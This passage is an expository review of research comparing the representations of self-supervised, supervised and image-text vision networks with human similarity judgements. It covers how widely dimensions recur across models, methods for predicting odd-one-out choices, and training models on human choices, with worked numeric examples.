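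The choice of pictures can also shift the human result, as the many texture dimensions in the study of materials suggest. The dominance of semantic dimensions in the THINGS data is therefore a result for one task and one set of photographs. To test whether a self-supervised model's dimensions are more visual than people's, a researcher could collect two sets of human judgements on the same triplets, one with the usual instruction and one about appearance alone, and see which set the model's dimensions match better.

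## Checking whether a dimension recurs in other models

Suppose a researcher finds a food dimension in a SimCLR network and confirms that people understand it. The dimension still might not have appeared if the network had started from different random weights or been trained on different images. Repeating the factorisation can't rule this out, because every repeat uses the same trained network, so the researcher has to look for the dimension in other models.

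Mahner and colleagues checked for recurring dimensions across 162 vision models. They ran 22,248 THINGS photographs (12 of each object) through each model and used non-negative factorisation to extract 50 dimensions per model, 8,100 in all. About 20 of the models were self-supervised, and most of the others had learned from labels.

### Scoring a match

Mahner and colleagues measure the agreement of two dimensions by the squared cosine of their columns of weights, a and b:

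$$s(a,b)=\frac{(a\cdot b)^2}{\|a\|^2\,\|b\|^2}$$

The result is 1 if the weights are proportional and 0 if no photograph has weight on both dimensions. Here are invented dimensions from three models.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| frog | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| fur hat | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column has length 1, so A and B agree at (0.48 + 0.48)² = 0.92, and A and C at 0.64² = 0.41.

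Non-negative columns usually overlap a little even when they are unrelated. To correct for this, Mahner and colleagues shuffle the photographs of the other model 1,000 times, match the dimensions again after each shuffle, and take the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold t. The corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. If t were 0.10 in the example, the corrected scores would be 0.91 for B and 0.34 for C. A dimension's universality is the average of its corrected scores over all the other models, which would be 0.63 in this example.

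Before scoring, an algorithm pairs the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another, maximising total agreement. If each dimension could take its best match, some of the other model's dimensions would be chosen repeatedly and 43% would never be chosen. The two methods rank the dimensions in nearly the same order (correlation 0.98). But one-to-one pairing penalises a model that splits "animals" into "mammals" and "birds" when other models have a single dimension for both.

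Two dimensions can match well and still have different meanings. In the earlier set of 100 photographs, ten showed animals, ten showed furry things and eight showed both. A dimension for animals in one model and a dimension for fur in another would have a squared cosine of 8²/(10 × 10) = 0.64, which is higher than any dimension in the study averaged across models.

### What the shared dimensions have in common

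Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Mahner and colleagues also repeated each model's factorisation from different random starts and scored the repeats against one another in the same way. The median score was 0.84, which serves as a ceiling, and the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. The ceiling would probably be lower if it also allowed for retraining the networks.

Four of the dimensions that they publish as examples show what the scores look like in practice.

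| Top-weighted images | Majority label | Universality |
|---|---|---|
| prepared food, mostly in close-up | semantic | 0.30 |
| plants, mostly green | both | 0.29 |
| round things such as dials and wheels | visual | 0.15 |
| no common theme | neither | 0.01 |

The ratings follow the same pattern. Online raters labelled 1,059 dimensions, each representing a cluster of similar ones, as "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. "Semantic" and "both" together made up 80% of the most universal dimensions. The share of "visual" dimensions hardly changed with universality.

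Raters often disagreed about individual dimensions, so a check that doesn't rely on them is useful. Mahner and colleagues predicted each dimension's weights from the objects' names, using the language model BERT, and separately from image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges. Dimensions that the names predicted better tended to be more universal (rank correlation 0.62), but universality was uncorrelated with how well the image statistics predicted a dimension (0.00). These statistics are simple and probably miss properties like "round" or "furry".

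A third measure is category consistency (η²), the share of a dimension's variance that lies between objects. With random weights, η² averages (C − 1)/(N − 1) for N photographs of C objects, or 0.08 for the THINGS photographs.

Across all 8,100 dimensions, η² had a rank correlation of 0.63 with universality. Differences between objects accounted for about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth. Even the least shared dimensions therefore vary with the kind of object more than chance would predict. A visual dimension such as "green" can also have a high η², so this result supports the ratings but could not replace them.

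A dimension's universality, or how widely it recurs across models, is almost unrelated to its importance within a model. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarity matrix. The median correlation between this loss and universality within models was 0.08. A researcher who interprets only the shared dimensions will get a more readable list but leave out much of what makes images similar in that model.

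The link between recurrence and meaning is also weaker in early layers, where the correlation between universality and semantic content was 0.26, against 0.61 in the penultimate layer. Dimensions in early layers recurred more (their average universality was 0.38, against 0.20 in the penultimate layer), but raters called only 3% of them semantic and 14% mixed. A dimension that recurs in early layers may well represent a colour or texture.

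### Does self-supervised training change what recurs?

Mahner and colleagues compared two groups of self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, ten in total, all trained on ImageNet. The first group, which they call contrastive, contained SimCLR, MoCo, Barlow Twins, SwAV and DeepCluster, although Barlow Twins, for one, is not strictly contrastive. The second group included RotNet, which learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and Jigsaw, which learns to reassemble an image from pieces. The first group had more universal dimensions, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065).

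A second comparison covered nine vision transformers trained on the same collection of captioned images. Some were trained with SimCLR, which uses only the images, some with CLIP, and some with SLIP, which combines the two methods. The CLIP models' dimensions were the least universal, but again the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

The training method may still matter despite these results. The correction multiplies each p value by five, the number of planned comparisons, so the uncorrected values were about 0.013 and 0.086. The estimated effects were large, and samples of ten and nine networks could easily miss a real difference. The second comparison suggests that a model doesn't need captions to learn widely shared dimensions, since SimCLR's dimensions were, if anything, more universal than CLIP's.

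Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. It would be safer to limit that conclusion to common design choices, because narrow training clearly lowers universality. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 supervised networks, and neither ImageNet accuracy nor the number of parameters predicted universality. But in 25 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different visual task from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, average universality for groups of tasks was between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all models. The networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest.

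### Why the VGG-16 study found mostly visual dimensions

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* found that visual and mixed dimensions dominate in VGG-16 and four other networks. This is compatible with the finding that the dimensions models share are mostly semantic, because the two studies count different things. The hypothetical 50-dimension network below would fit both findings.

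| | Semantic | Mixed | Visual | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Other | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 50 |

Eight of the ten widely shared dimensions are semantic or mixed, but 21 of the 29 dimensions with any pattern are visual or mixed. Mixed dimensions are counted with the semantic ones in the first figure and with the visual ones in the second. The real figures are similar, since raters in the 162-model study called only 19% of the penultimate-layer dimensions purely semantic.

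The extraction methods differ too. The VGG-16 study fitted VICE to choices among random triplets. Most of these contain three unrelated objects, so broad resemblances such as colour and shape can often decide the choice. Mahner and colleagues' factorisation mostly describes which images are close neighbours, and close neighbours are more likely to show the same kind of thing. VICE also discards dimensions that few objects score on, while the factorisation always returns 50. This may be one reason why experts found few of VGG-16's dimensions unclear, whereas online raters saw no pattern in most of the least universal dimensions.

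The range of models probably matters less, because VGG-16 is one of the 162. The same raters could therefore label the VGG-16 dimensions that each method produces, which would separate the effect of the method from that of the raters.

### Shared dimensions in brains and human choices

If models share dimensions because those dimensions capture something about the visual world, brains might share them too. Mahner and colleagues used each model's 50 dimensions to predict activity at 298 recording sites in two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. The sites were in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better they predicted this activity (a correlation of 0.74). Within models, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted it better than the other half.

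Human odd-one-out choices gave a similar result. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for random guessing. All 50 dimensions predicted about 44%, so the less universal half added little. Across models, universality correlated with accuracy on these choices at 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.58 when Mahner and colleagues controlled for category consistency, so grouping photographs by object explains only part of the link.

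There is also some evidence that training a model to match human similarity judgements tends to make it more like other models. Nine models that had received this extra training had an average universality of 0.258, compared with 0.203 before, and eight of the nine increased.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used principal components as their dimensions, taking more than 200,000 from many layers of each network. They scored each component by using linear regression to predict its values from all the activations of each other network, then taking the median accuracy across those networks. They then predicted the same component from the brain activity of eight people who had viewed 872 photographs in a scanner.

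Most components were specific to one network and poorly predicted from brain activity, but a few were shared across networks and well predicted. This held for 20 networks that differed only in their random initialization, for 19 supervised networks with different architectures, and for nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, most of them self-supervised. In the last group, universality and similarity to the brain had a rank correlation of 0.68. Components that account for more variance tend to be more universal, and controlling for variance lowered the correlation to 0.32. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal components of each network, its overall match with the brain did not fall.

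Images of people, animals, food and sports formed separate clusters in the 100 most universal components from the penultimate layers of those nine networks. Image similarities computed from these components had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities computed from captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal. This is good evidence that the networks, most of which are self-supervised, share semantic content. It is weaker evidence about single dimensions, because Chen and Bonner examined the 100 components together, and a component can recur without having a meaning that anyone could name. Their regression can also score a component as universal when another network spreads the same information over many coordinates, unlike Mahner and colleagues' one-to-one matching.

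### Could the images or the method produce the pattern?

Mahner and colleagues applied their procedure to inputs that involved no learning.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | trained models | 0.196 |
| Random noise | trained models | 0.030 |
| Image pixels | trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | trained models | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | untrained networks | 0.223 |

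Noise, pixels and untrained networks barely match the dimensions that trained models share, so the method doesn't create those dimensions. But untrained networks matched one another about as well as trained ones did, so the test photographs and the design of the networks are enough to make dimensions recur without training. Chen and Bonner also found shared components in untrained networks, and these mainly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark. A high universality score is informative only relative to the models used to compute it. Chen and Bonner point out that if several networks all learned to count red pixels, that feature would be universal among them.

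Shared training data are harder to rule out. Many of the 162 models learned from ImageNet, and most of those also learned its labels. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of models on datasets whose overlap they controlled. In another experiment, they kept the images the same and varied the task, labelling the images by shape, digit or colour. Representations were generally more alike when the data or the tasks overlapped more, and most alike when both overlapped.

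Four versions of Konkle and Alvarez's contrastive model, all trained without labels, differ only in their training pictures, so comparing them shows how the pictures affect universality. Universality was 0.106 for the version trained on ImageNet, 0.102 for another broad collection of objects, 0.086 for scenes and 0.056 for faces. The face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so the number of pictures does not explain the order. Chen and Bonner did find some components shared among networks trained on objects, scenes or faces, but they describe that analysis as preliminary. Even collections with no picture in common consist of photographs that people chose to take, often with one object in the middle, and this could encourage similar dimensions.

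The effect of ImageNet's labels is easier to check. A researcher could recalculate universality among the self-supervised models alone, using the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues have published. If the food dimension still scored high, its recurrence would not depend on the labels, although the models would still share many training images.

### The debate over convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that as models become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. It suggests that brains and networks may resemble each other because their tasks and data are similar.

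Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence that models converge comes from how researchers measure similarity. Measures that compare all the pairwise similarities in two models tend to give higher scores when the representations have more dimensions, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge when they do not.

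To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images in one model, repeated the whole analysis including the choice of the best layers, and treated the 95th percentile of the shuffled results as zero. They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. The vision models included DINOv2, which is self-supervised, as well as supervised and image-text models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, a common measure based on all pairs of items. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

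The models agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. If one model places a dog at distance 1 from a wolf and 2 from a cat, and another places it at 1 and 10, the order is the same but the distances differ. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that measures of order and distance also differ in scale, so it tests both among near neighbours and across the whole set.

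This criticism only slightly weakens the 162-model study, because Mahner and colleagues used essentially the same shuffling correction, one layer per model in the main analysis, the same number of dimensions for every model, and far more images. Their results also don't support the larger claim that vision models become more alike as they improve, which need not be true for a food dimension to recur in many of them. Universality had a rank correlation of −0.04 with accuracy on ImageNet, so the more accurate models were no more likely to share their dimensions.

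## Predicting human similarity judgements from model dimensions

A dimension can recur in many models and still have little to do with how people compare objects. Researchers test the connection by using a model's representations to predict human similarity judgements. They can score the model as it is, or first adjust it using some of the judgements. Adjusting the model usually raises its score, but makes the score weaker evidence about the dimensions the model learned before the adjustment.

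The table lists the main methods, with figures for a representation of 2,048 numbers.

| Method | Numbers learned from human judgements | Same score if the model's axes are rotated? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw odd-one-out accuracy | 0 | yes |
| Correlation of similarity matrices | 0 | yes |
| Reweighting coordinates | 2,048 | no |
| Linear transformation to six dimensions | 12,288 | yes |
| Full linear transformation | about 4.2 million | yes |
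| Predicting 49 human dimensions | about 100,000, plus the dimensions themselves | yes |

Of these methods, only reweighting gives a result that depends on the model's own axes. The others, in their usual forms, would give the same score to a model whose individual coordinates meant nothing on their own.

### Raw accuracy, chance and the noise ceiling

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) computes the cosine similarity between the representations of each pair of images in a triplet. The image outside the most similar pair is the model's odd one out, and accuracy is the share of triplets in which a person made the same choice. The paper uses cosine similarity rather than dot products because it nearly always gives similar or better accuracy. A dot product can be large simply because the representations have large magnitudes. For the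 representations (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (4, 4), the second and third have the largest dot product, although the first two point in almost the same direction.

An accuracy of 50% sounds poor, but guessing would give 33.3% and the noise ceiling for the THINGS judgements is about 67%. The model has therefore made half of the possible gain over guessing:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}=\frac{50-33.3}{67-33.3}\approx 0.5$$

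A simple way to estimate a ceiling on prediction accuracy is to collect many answers to each triplet and average the share that chose the most popular one. This estimate is slightly too high when people are unsure. If 25 people all guessed at random, the most popular of the three answers would get about 43% of the votes on average.

A ceiling applies only to scores calculated in the same way. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected five answers per triplet and set the ceiling by measuring how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. If four people choose the van and one chooses the apple, agreement is 80%. But the researchers scored models against the majority answer, so a model that chose the van would get full marks. A model could therefore score above the ceiling without predicting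 people's answers better than is possible, and some models scored 68% on a set of triplets with a ceiling of 62%.

The same study reports raw THINGS accuracies for vision transformers of one size, which makes the training methods easier to compare. DINOv2 scored 51.2%, DINO 46.8%, the image-text model SigLIP 43.2% and a supervised model 34.9%. Given the study's ceiling of 66.7%, these scores are 54%, 40%, 30% and 5% of the possible gain over chance. According to the method section, the scores are based on dot products, so differences in the length of the representation vectors may explain part of the gap.

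In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many more models. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10), and neither the design of a network nor its number of parameters made a consistent difference. The training objective did make a consistent difference, and networks with the same ResNet-50 design but different objectives had clearly different scores.

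Among self-supervised models, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people more often than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, although their ImageNet accuracy was lower. RotNet and Jigsaw did much worse than all five. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that training with negatives improves agreement with people. This is plausible, but the five models also differ in other ways, and DINOv2's high score shows that a model can agree well with people without training on negatives.

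Raw accuracy involves no fitting, so researchers need to hold out images only if they use the score to choose a layer or a similarity measure. They should then make the choice on one set of objects and report the result for another. Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better of two layers for supervised ImageNet models but used a fixed layer for self-supervised ones, which slightly favours the supervised models.

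### Comparing similarity matrices

In addition to comparing choices, researchers compare degrees of similarity by correlating a model's similarity matrix with a human one, counting each pair of images once.

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared similarities from 27 models with human similarities derived from the 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements. SimCLR and supervised models both had correlations of around 0.4, and CLIP models were slightly higher, at around 0.5. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, reached only about 0.1. Adding category labels to a SimCLR network after its self-supervised training raised its correlation to about 0.45.

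A model's similarity scores can correlate highly with people's judgements even if the model only distinguishes broad categories. Suppose a set contains four animals and four vehicles. People rate the similarity of every animal-vehicle pair as 0. Within each category, they rate half of the pairs 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A model gives every pair within a category a score of 1 and every other pair 0. Its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings, although it does not distinguish between one animal and another or one vehicle and another.

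Correlating two finished similarity matrices does not require held-out images. However, each image appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty of the correlation, researchers should resample images rather than pairs, because resampling pairs makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Reweighting the coordinates

A model may represent the properties that people care about but give them the wrong importance. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each coordinate's contribution to the similarity by a number learned from human judgements:

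$$S_{ij}=\sum_k w_k\,x_{ik}\,x_{jk}$$

In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for "animal" and the second for "grass in the background".

| Image | Original coordinates | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| dog on grass | (1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| cat on a sofa | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| tractor on grass | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |

The dog's dot product is 4 with the tractor and 1 with the cat, so the cat is the odd one out. Weighting the grass coordinate by 0.1 reduces the dog's similarity to the tractor to 0.4, so the tractor becomes the odd one out. After the rotation, no non-negative weights can make the tractor the odd one out, because each coordinate now mixes "animal" with "grass". The dog's similarity to the cat is 1.5w₁ − 0.5w₂, which is always below its similarity to the tractor, 3w₁ + w₂.

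If reweighting a model's coordinates improves its predictions of human similarity judgements more on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones, this could be evidence that single coordinates match properties people use. Without that comparison, an improvement only shows that the coordinates' original weights were not ideal.

Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, report reweighting results from earlier work by Peterson and colleagues. The model was VGG-19, a supervised network whose last hidden layer has 4,096 coordinates. People had rated the similarity of every pair of images within each of six sets of 120. The table shows R², the share of variance in these ratings that each method explained, with Jha and colleagues' own method in the last column.

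| Image set | Raw | Reweighted | Reduced to 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Varied images | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

When a method learns from human judgements, the researcher has to hold out whole images. If only some pairs are held out, both images in each test pair also appear in training pairs, and the method may have learned something specific to those photographs. With 120 images split into six groups of 20, each round trains on the 4,950 pairs among 100 images and tests on the 190 pairs among the other 20. Pairs that combine a training image with a test image belong in neither set.

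### How few dimensions are enough

Jha and colleagues asked how far they could shrink VGG-19's 4,096 coordinates and still predict the ratings. They learned a table of numbers B that turns each representation F into a shorter list, and minimised

$$\sum_{i,j}\left((BF_i)\cdot(BF_j)-s_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\|B\|^2$$

Here s_ij is the average human rating for images i and j. Six dimensions explained 60% of the variance in the animal ratings and 49% in the varied set. For vehicles, 16 dimensions explained 45%. The predictions hardly improved beyond 10 to 20 dimensions.

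The dimensions also seemed interpretable. The main dimension for animals ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the main one for the varied set ran from inanimate objects to dogs and humans. With two dimensions, the animals formed two groups, primates and everything else. Six dimensions also separated birds, rodents, wild cats and grazing animals.

Each of these six dimensions combines all 4,096 coordinates of VGG-19, with weights learned from human ratings. Rotating the six together would leave every prediction unchanged, so Jha and colleagues had to choose a rotation before interpreting them. They used the directions along which the images varied most.

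When the representations were instead shortened without using the ratings, by keeping the 64 directions of greatest variance and then reweighting them, R² for the animals was only 0.47. The directions that vary most in the network are therefore not the ones most relevant to human similarity judgements, which is a reason not to judge a dimension's relevance by how much of the model's variance it explains.

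The number of dimensions also depends on the images. A system trained on one domain, such as vehicles, predicted ratings poorly in the other domains. Six dimensions may be enough for 120 animals, but SPoSE and similar methods found 35 to 66 for the 1,854 objects in THINGS. Jha and colleagues' result is good evidence that a supervised network contains far more dimensions than are needed to predict these ratings. They did not test a self-supervised model on the ratings.

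### A full linear transformation

A full linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the coordinates in any way. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a square matrix W and defined the similarity of images i and j as (Wx_i)·(Wx_j). They chose W to maximize the probability of people's odd-one-out choices under Zheng and colleagues' choice rule, with a penalty on large entries in W.

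With 2,048 coordinates, W has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 1.46 million judgements, so overfitting is a serious risk. Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into two groups, learned W from triplets in one and tested it on triplets in the other. If 80% of the objects are used for training, about 51% of random triplets contain only training objects and 0.8% contain only test objects. That leaves roughly 750,000 judgements for training and 12,000 for testing. The rest can't be used because their triplets mix objects from both groups.

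The transformation raised accuracy substantially and reduced the differences between models trained with different objectives. Image-text models reached between 60% and 61.5%, compared with 64% for VICE, which learns its dimensions directly from human choices. A very large supervised model trained on three billion images did equally well, so captions are not necessary for a high score. Accuracy varied little among the image-text models, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap.

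The same transformations also improved agreement with two other sets of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The benefit of W therefore extended beyond the THINGS photographs and the odd-one-out task.

The 2024 study reports figures for individual models. Its transformation is more constrained, with a penalty for moving far from the original representation. The last two columns cover the further training described below.

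| Model | Training | Raw | Transformed | Further training without human judgements | Further training with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | self-supervised | 46.8% | 56.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| CapPa | writing captions | 40.6% | 61.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| ViT-B | labels | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |

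SigLIP predicts people's choices less well than both DINO models before the transformation, but better than both after it. Its representation contains more of the information needed to predict those choices, but its raw similarities reflect less of that information. A claim that one kind of model is "more human-like" than another therefore has to specify whether the models are compared before or after fitting.

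A good score after a transformation shows that the relevant information is present and that a linear rule can extract it, but not that the information was prominent in the original representation. If W makes a direction ten times longer, that direction contributes a hundred times more to every dot product. A "food" direction that hardly affected the original similarities could then determine most choices between food and other things.

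### Which human dimensions can be recovered?

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between concepts. To find these differences, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and assigned each one to the VICE dimension, out of 45, with the highest combined weight for the two objects that people paired. The best possible accuracy on these triplets is 100%, since VICE predicted them all correctly.

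Networks represented concepts such as food and animals well, while royal and sports-related objects were among the worst represented. After the linear transformation, image-text models and the very large supervised model did much better on sports than all the other models. The raw scores were less regular. For a vehicle dimension, some supervised ResNets were the best and image-text models were among the worst.

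The sorting rule is flawed because it may count some triplets towards a concept that had no part in the choice. Suppose two objects each have a weight of 1 on "red", and weights of 3 and 0 on "sports". Their combined weight is higher for "sports", but that dimension adds nothing to their dot product because one of them has no weight on it.

In a second test, Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear regression to predict each object's weights on the VICE dimensions from a model's representation. For most models, R² was above 0.7 for the most important dimensions and lower for the less important ones. The sports dimension may be hard to predict because a racket, a ball and a skate are all used for sport but look different, and because the regression has little to learn from when a concept has few examples.

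### DimPred and its limits

*A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* introduces DimPred, which uses this kind of regression to predict the similarity of new images. DimPred predicts an image's weights on the 49 SPoSE dimensions from a network's activations, setting negative predictions to zero. It then computes a similarity matrix from these weights with the choice rule, as the VGG-16 study did.

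Of the 53 networks tested on the 1,854 THINGS photographs, an image-text model did best, with a correlation of 0.89 between predicted and human similarities. Its predictions did not use the human weights for the objects it was tested on. But the "human" similarities in this test were calculated from the same 49 dimensions that DimPred is trained to predict, so new human judgements of other images provide a better test.

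| Image sets | Highest correlation | Better than raw similarity | Better than reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of varied images | 0.86 | 256 of 265 comparisons | 231 of 265 |
| Five sets from one category each | 0.54 | 73 of 265 | 59 of 265 |

The varied sets included 48 objects that are not in THINGS, so the regression generalises to new kinds of object. It fails on sets that contain only animals, cars, fruits, furniture or vegetables, where simpler methods usually do better.

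An invented example shows why. The first weight is for "animal" and the second for "striped".

| Animal | Weights |
|---|---|
| cat | (2.0, 0.1) |
| tiger | (2.0, 0.2) |
| frog | (1.9, 0.1) |

The dot products are 4.02 for the cat and tiger, 3.81 for the cat and frog, and 3.82 for the tiger and frog. The choice rule gives the cat and tiger a probability of only 0.38, close to chance, although most people would presumably pair them. The large "animal" weights contribute almost equally to every pair, and the other dimensions do little to separate one animal from another.

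One reviewer of *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* thought this limitation was more basic than a lack of data, because the 49 dimensions mostly describe differences between categories. The reviewer also asked for noise ceilings, which are needed to judge how good a correlation of 0.86 is. A low ceiling could partly explain the poor result on the single-category sets, but not why simpler methods predicted the same judgements better.

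A second reviewer asked whether DimPred finds human-like structure in the network or imposes it, and suggested fitting it to shuffled or arbitrary dimensions. DimPred's success on new objects is evidence against the extreme possibility that the regression merely memorised the training objects, but it doesn't show how prominent the human-like structure was before the regression was fitted.

In their reply, the researchers said they intended DimPred mainly as a resource and not as a source of strong conclusions about networks and people. They planned to add noise ceilings where possible and to consider a shuffling test.

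### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

Two of these studies seem to disagree about self-supervised models, but they use "fine" for different abilities and test different models. In the 2024 study, DINO was the best model on fine-grained judgements before any adjustment, while Takahashi and colleagues concluded that self-supervised models lack fine-grained agreement with people.

The 2024 study introduced Levels, a set of odd-one-out judgements made by 473 people. Fine-grained triplets show three images from the same ImageNet category, such as one breed of dog. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories. Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

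| Model | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

When all three photographs show the same kind of thing, people have to rely on properties such as pose, colour and background. Training a model to match different views of the same photograph probably encourages it to represent some of these properties. DINO was also best at predicting similarity ratings within one domain, such as pairs of animals, with an average correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for SigLIP.

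Takahashi and colleagues removed the names of the 1,854 objects and tried to match each object in the human data with its counterpart in the model, using only the distances between objects. Suppose that in the human data the distance is 1 between dog and wolf, 5 between dog and car, and 6 between wolf and car. If a model has three unnamed points with the same distances, only one matching fits. If both animals were equally far from the car, the distances could not distinguish the dog from the wolf.

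Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the matching Γ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

D contains the human distances, D′ contains the model distances, and Γ_ik is the strength of the match between human object i and model object k. Takahashi and colleagues count an object as finely matched if its strongest match is the same object, and as coarsely matched if its strongest match is any object in the same category.

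The best CLIP models matched about 20% of objects correctly, and some supervised models about 10%. SimCLR models stayed at chance. Even in the most accurate of the 500 solutions computed for each model, the best self-supervised model, SEER, matched only 1.5% of objects, or 27. In the most favourable solution, SimCLR and SEER did better on categories, with about 25% correct against 17% by chance. SimCLR's clusters of objects agreed with human categories about as well as supervised models' clusters did.

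To pass this test, a model must place a wolf at the right distance from a fox, a sled and a spoon, relative to everything else. The ability to distinguish poses in two photographs of wolves does not help. DINO's success on Levels and SimCLR's failure at matching are therefore compatible. Takahashi and colleagues did not test DINO, and the 2024 study did not test SimCLR, so running each model on the other test would show how much of the contrast comes from the models.

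The matching result may also exaggerate SimCLR's weakness. Many supervised and CLIP models were also at chance in the solution with the smallest error, and beat chance only when the researchers selected the most accurate solution. The search often misses good matches, so a rate near zero doesn't prove that none exist. The human distances within a category are also uncertain, because random triplets rarely contain three objects from the same category. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only one random triplet in 1,000 would contain three animals.

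There is better evidence that labels help. After further training on ImageNet categories, some SimCLR networks matched about 10% of objects. This improvement needed only single category names, not full captions.

### SimCLR and CLIP with the same pictures

Image-text models usually learn from far more images than self-supervised models do, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of captions. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues compared models trained with SimCLR, CLIP and SLIP, which combines the two, using the same architecture and the same set of captioned images.

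The human data came from two learning tasks instead of similarity judgements. In one, 91 people saw a new THINGS photograph in each of 120 trials and decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like it. Unknown to them, the answer depended on one of three human-derived dimensions, which were how metallic, how food-related and how animal-related the object was. In the other, 82 people chose between two photographs in each of 60 trials to earn rewards that depended on one of the same dimensions. The researchers trained a simple linear model on each network's representations of the earlier photographs, then used its estimates to predict each person's next choice.

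At every model size, CLIP predicted people's choices better than SimCLR, and the combination of the two did best. The number of pictures therefore can't fully explain CLIP's advantage, though a picture with a caption may contain more information than a picture alone.

Yet SimCLR's representations were more similar overall to the human-derived dimensions that defined the tasks. Overall similarity to the human dimensions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will predict what people learn about one of them, so researchers interested in a particular dimension should test it directly.

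### Training models on human choices

Human judgements can also change a model permanently. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, wanted to rearrange broad categories without disturbing which individual images are close together. Their gLocal method learns a linear transformation that minimises

$$(1-\alpha)L_{\text{global}}+\alpha L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\|W-cI\|^2$$

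L_global is the error in predicting human choices. L_local is large when the similarities among ImageNet pictures change, particularly for close neighbours. The weight α balances these two terms. The last term keeps W near cI, a matrix that would only rescale the representation.

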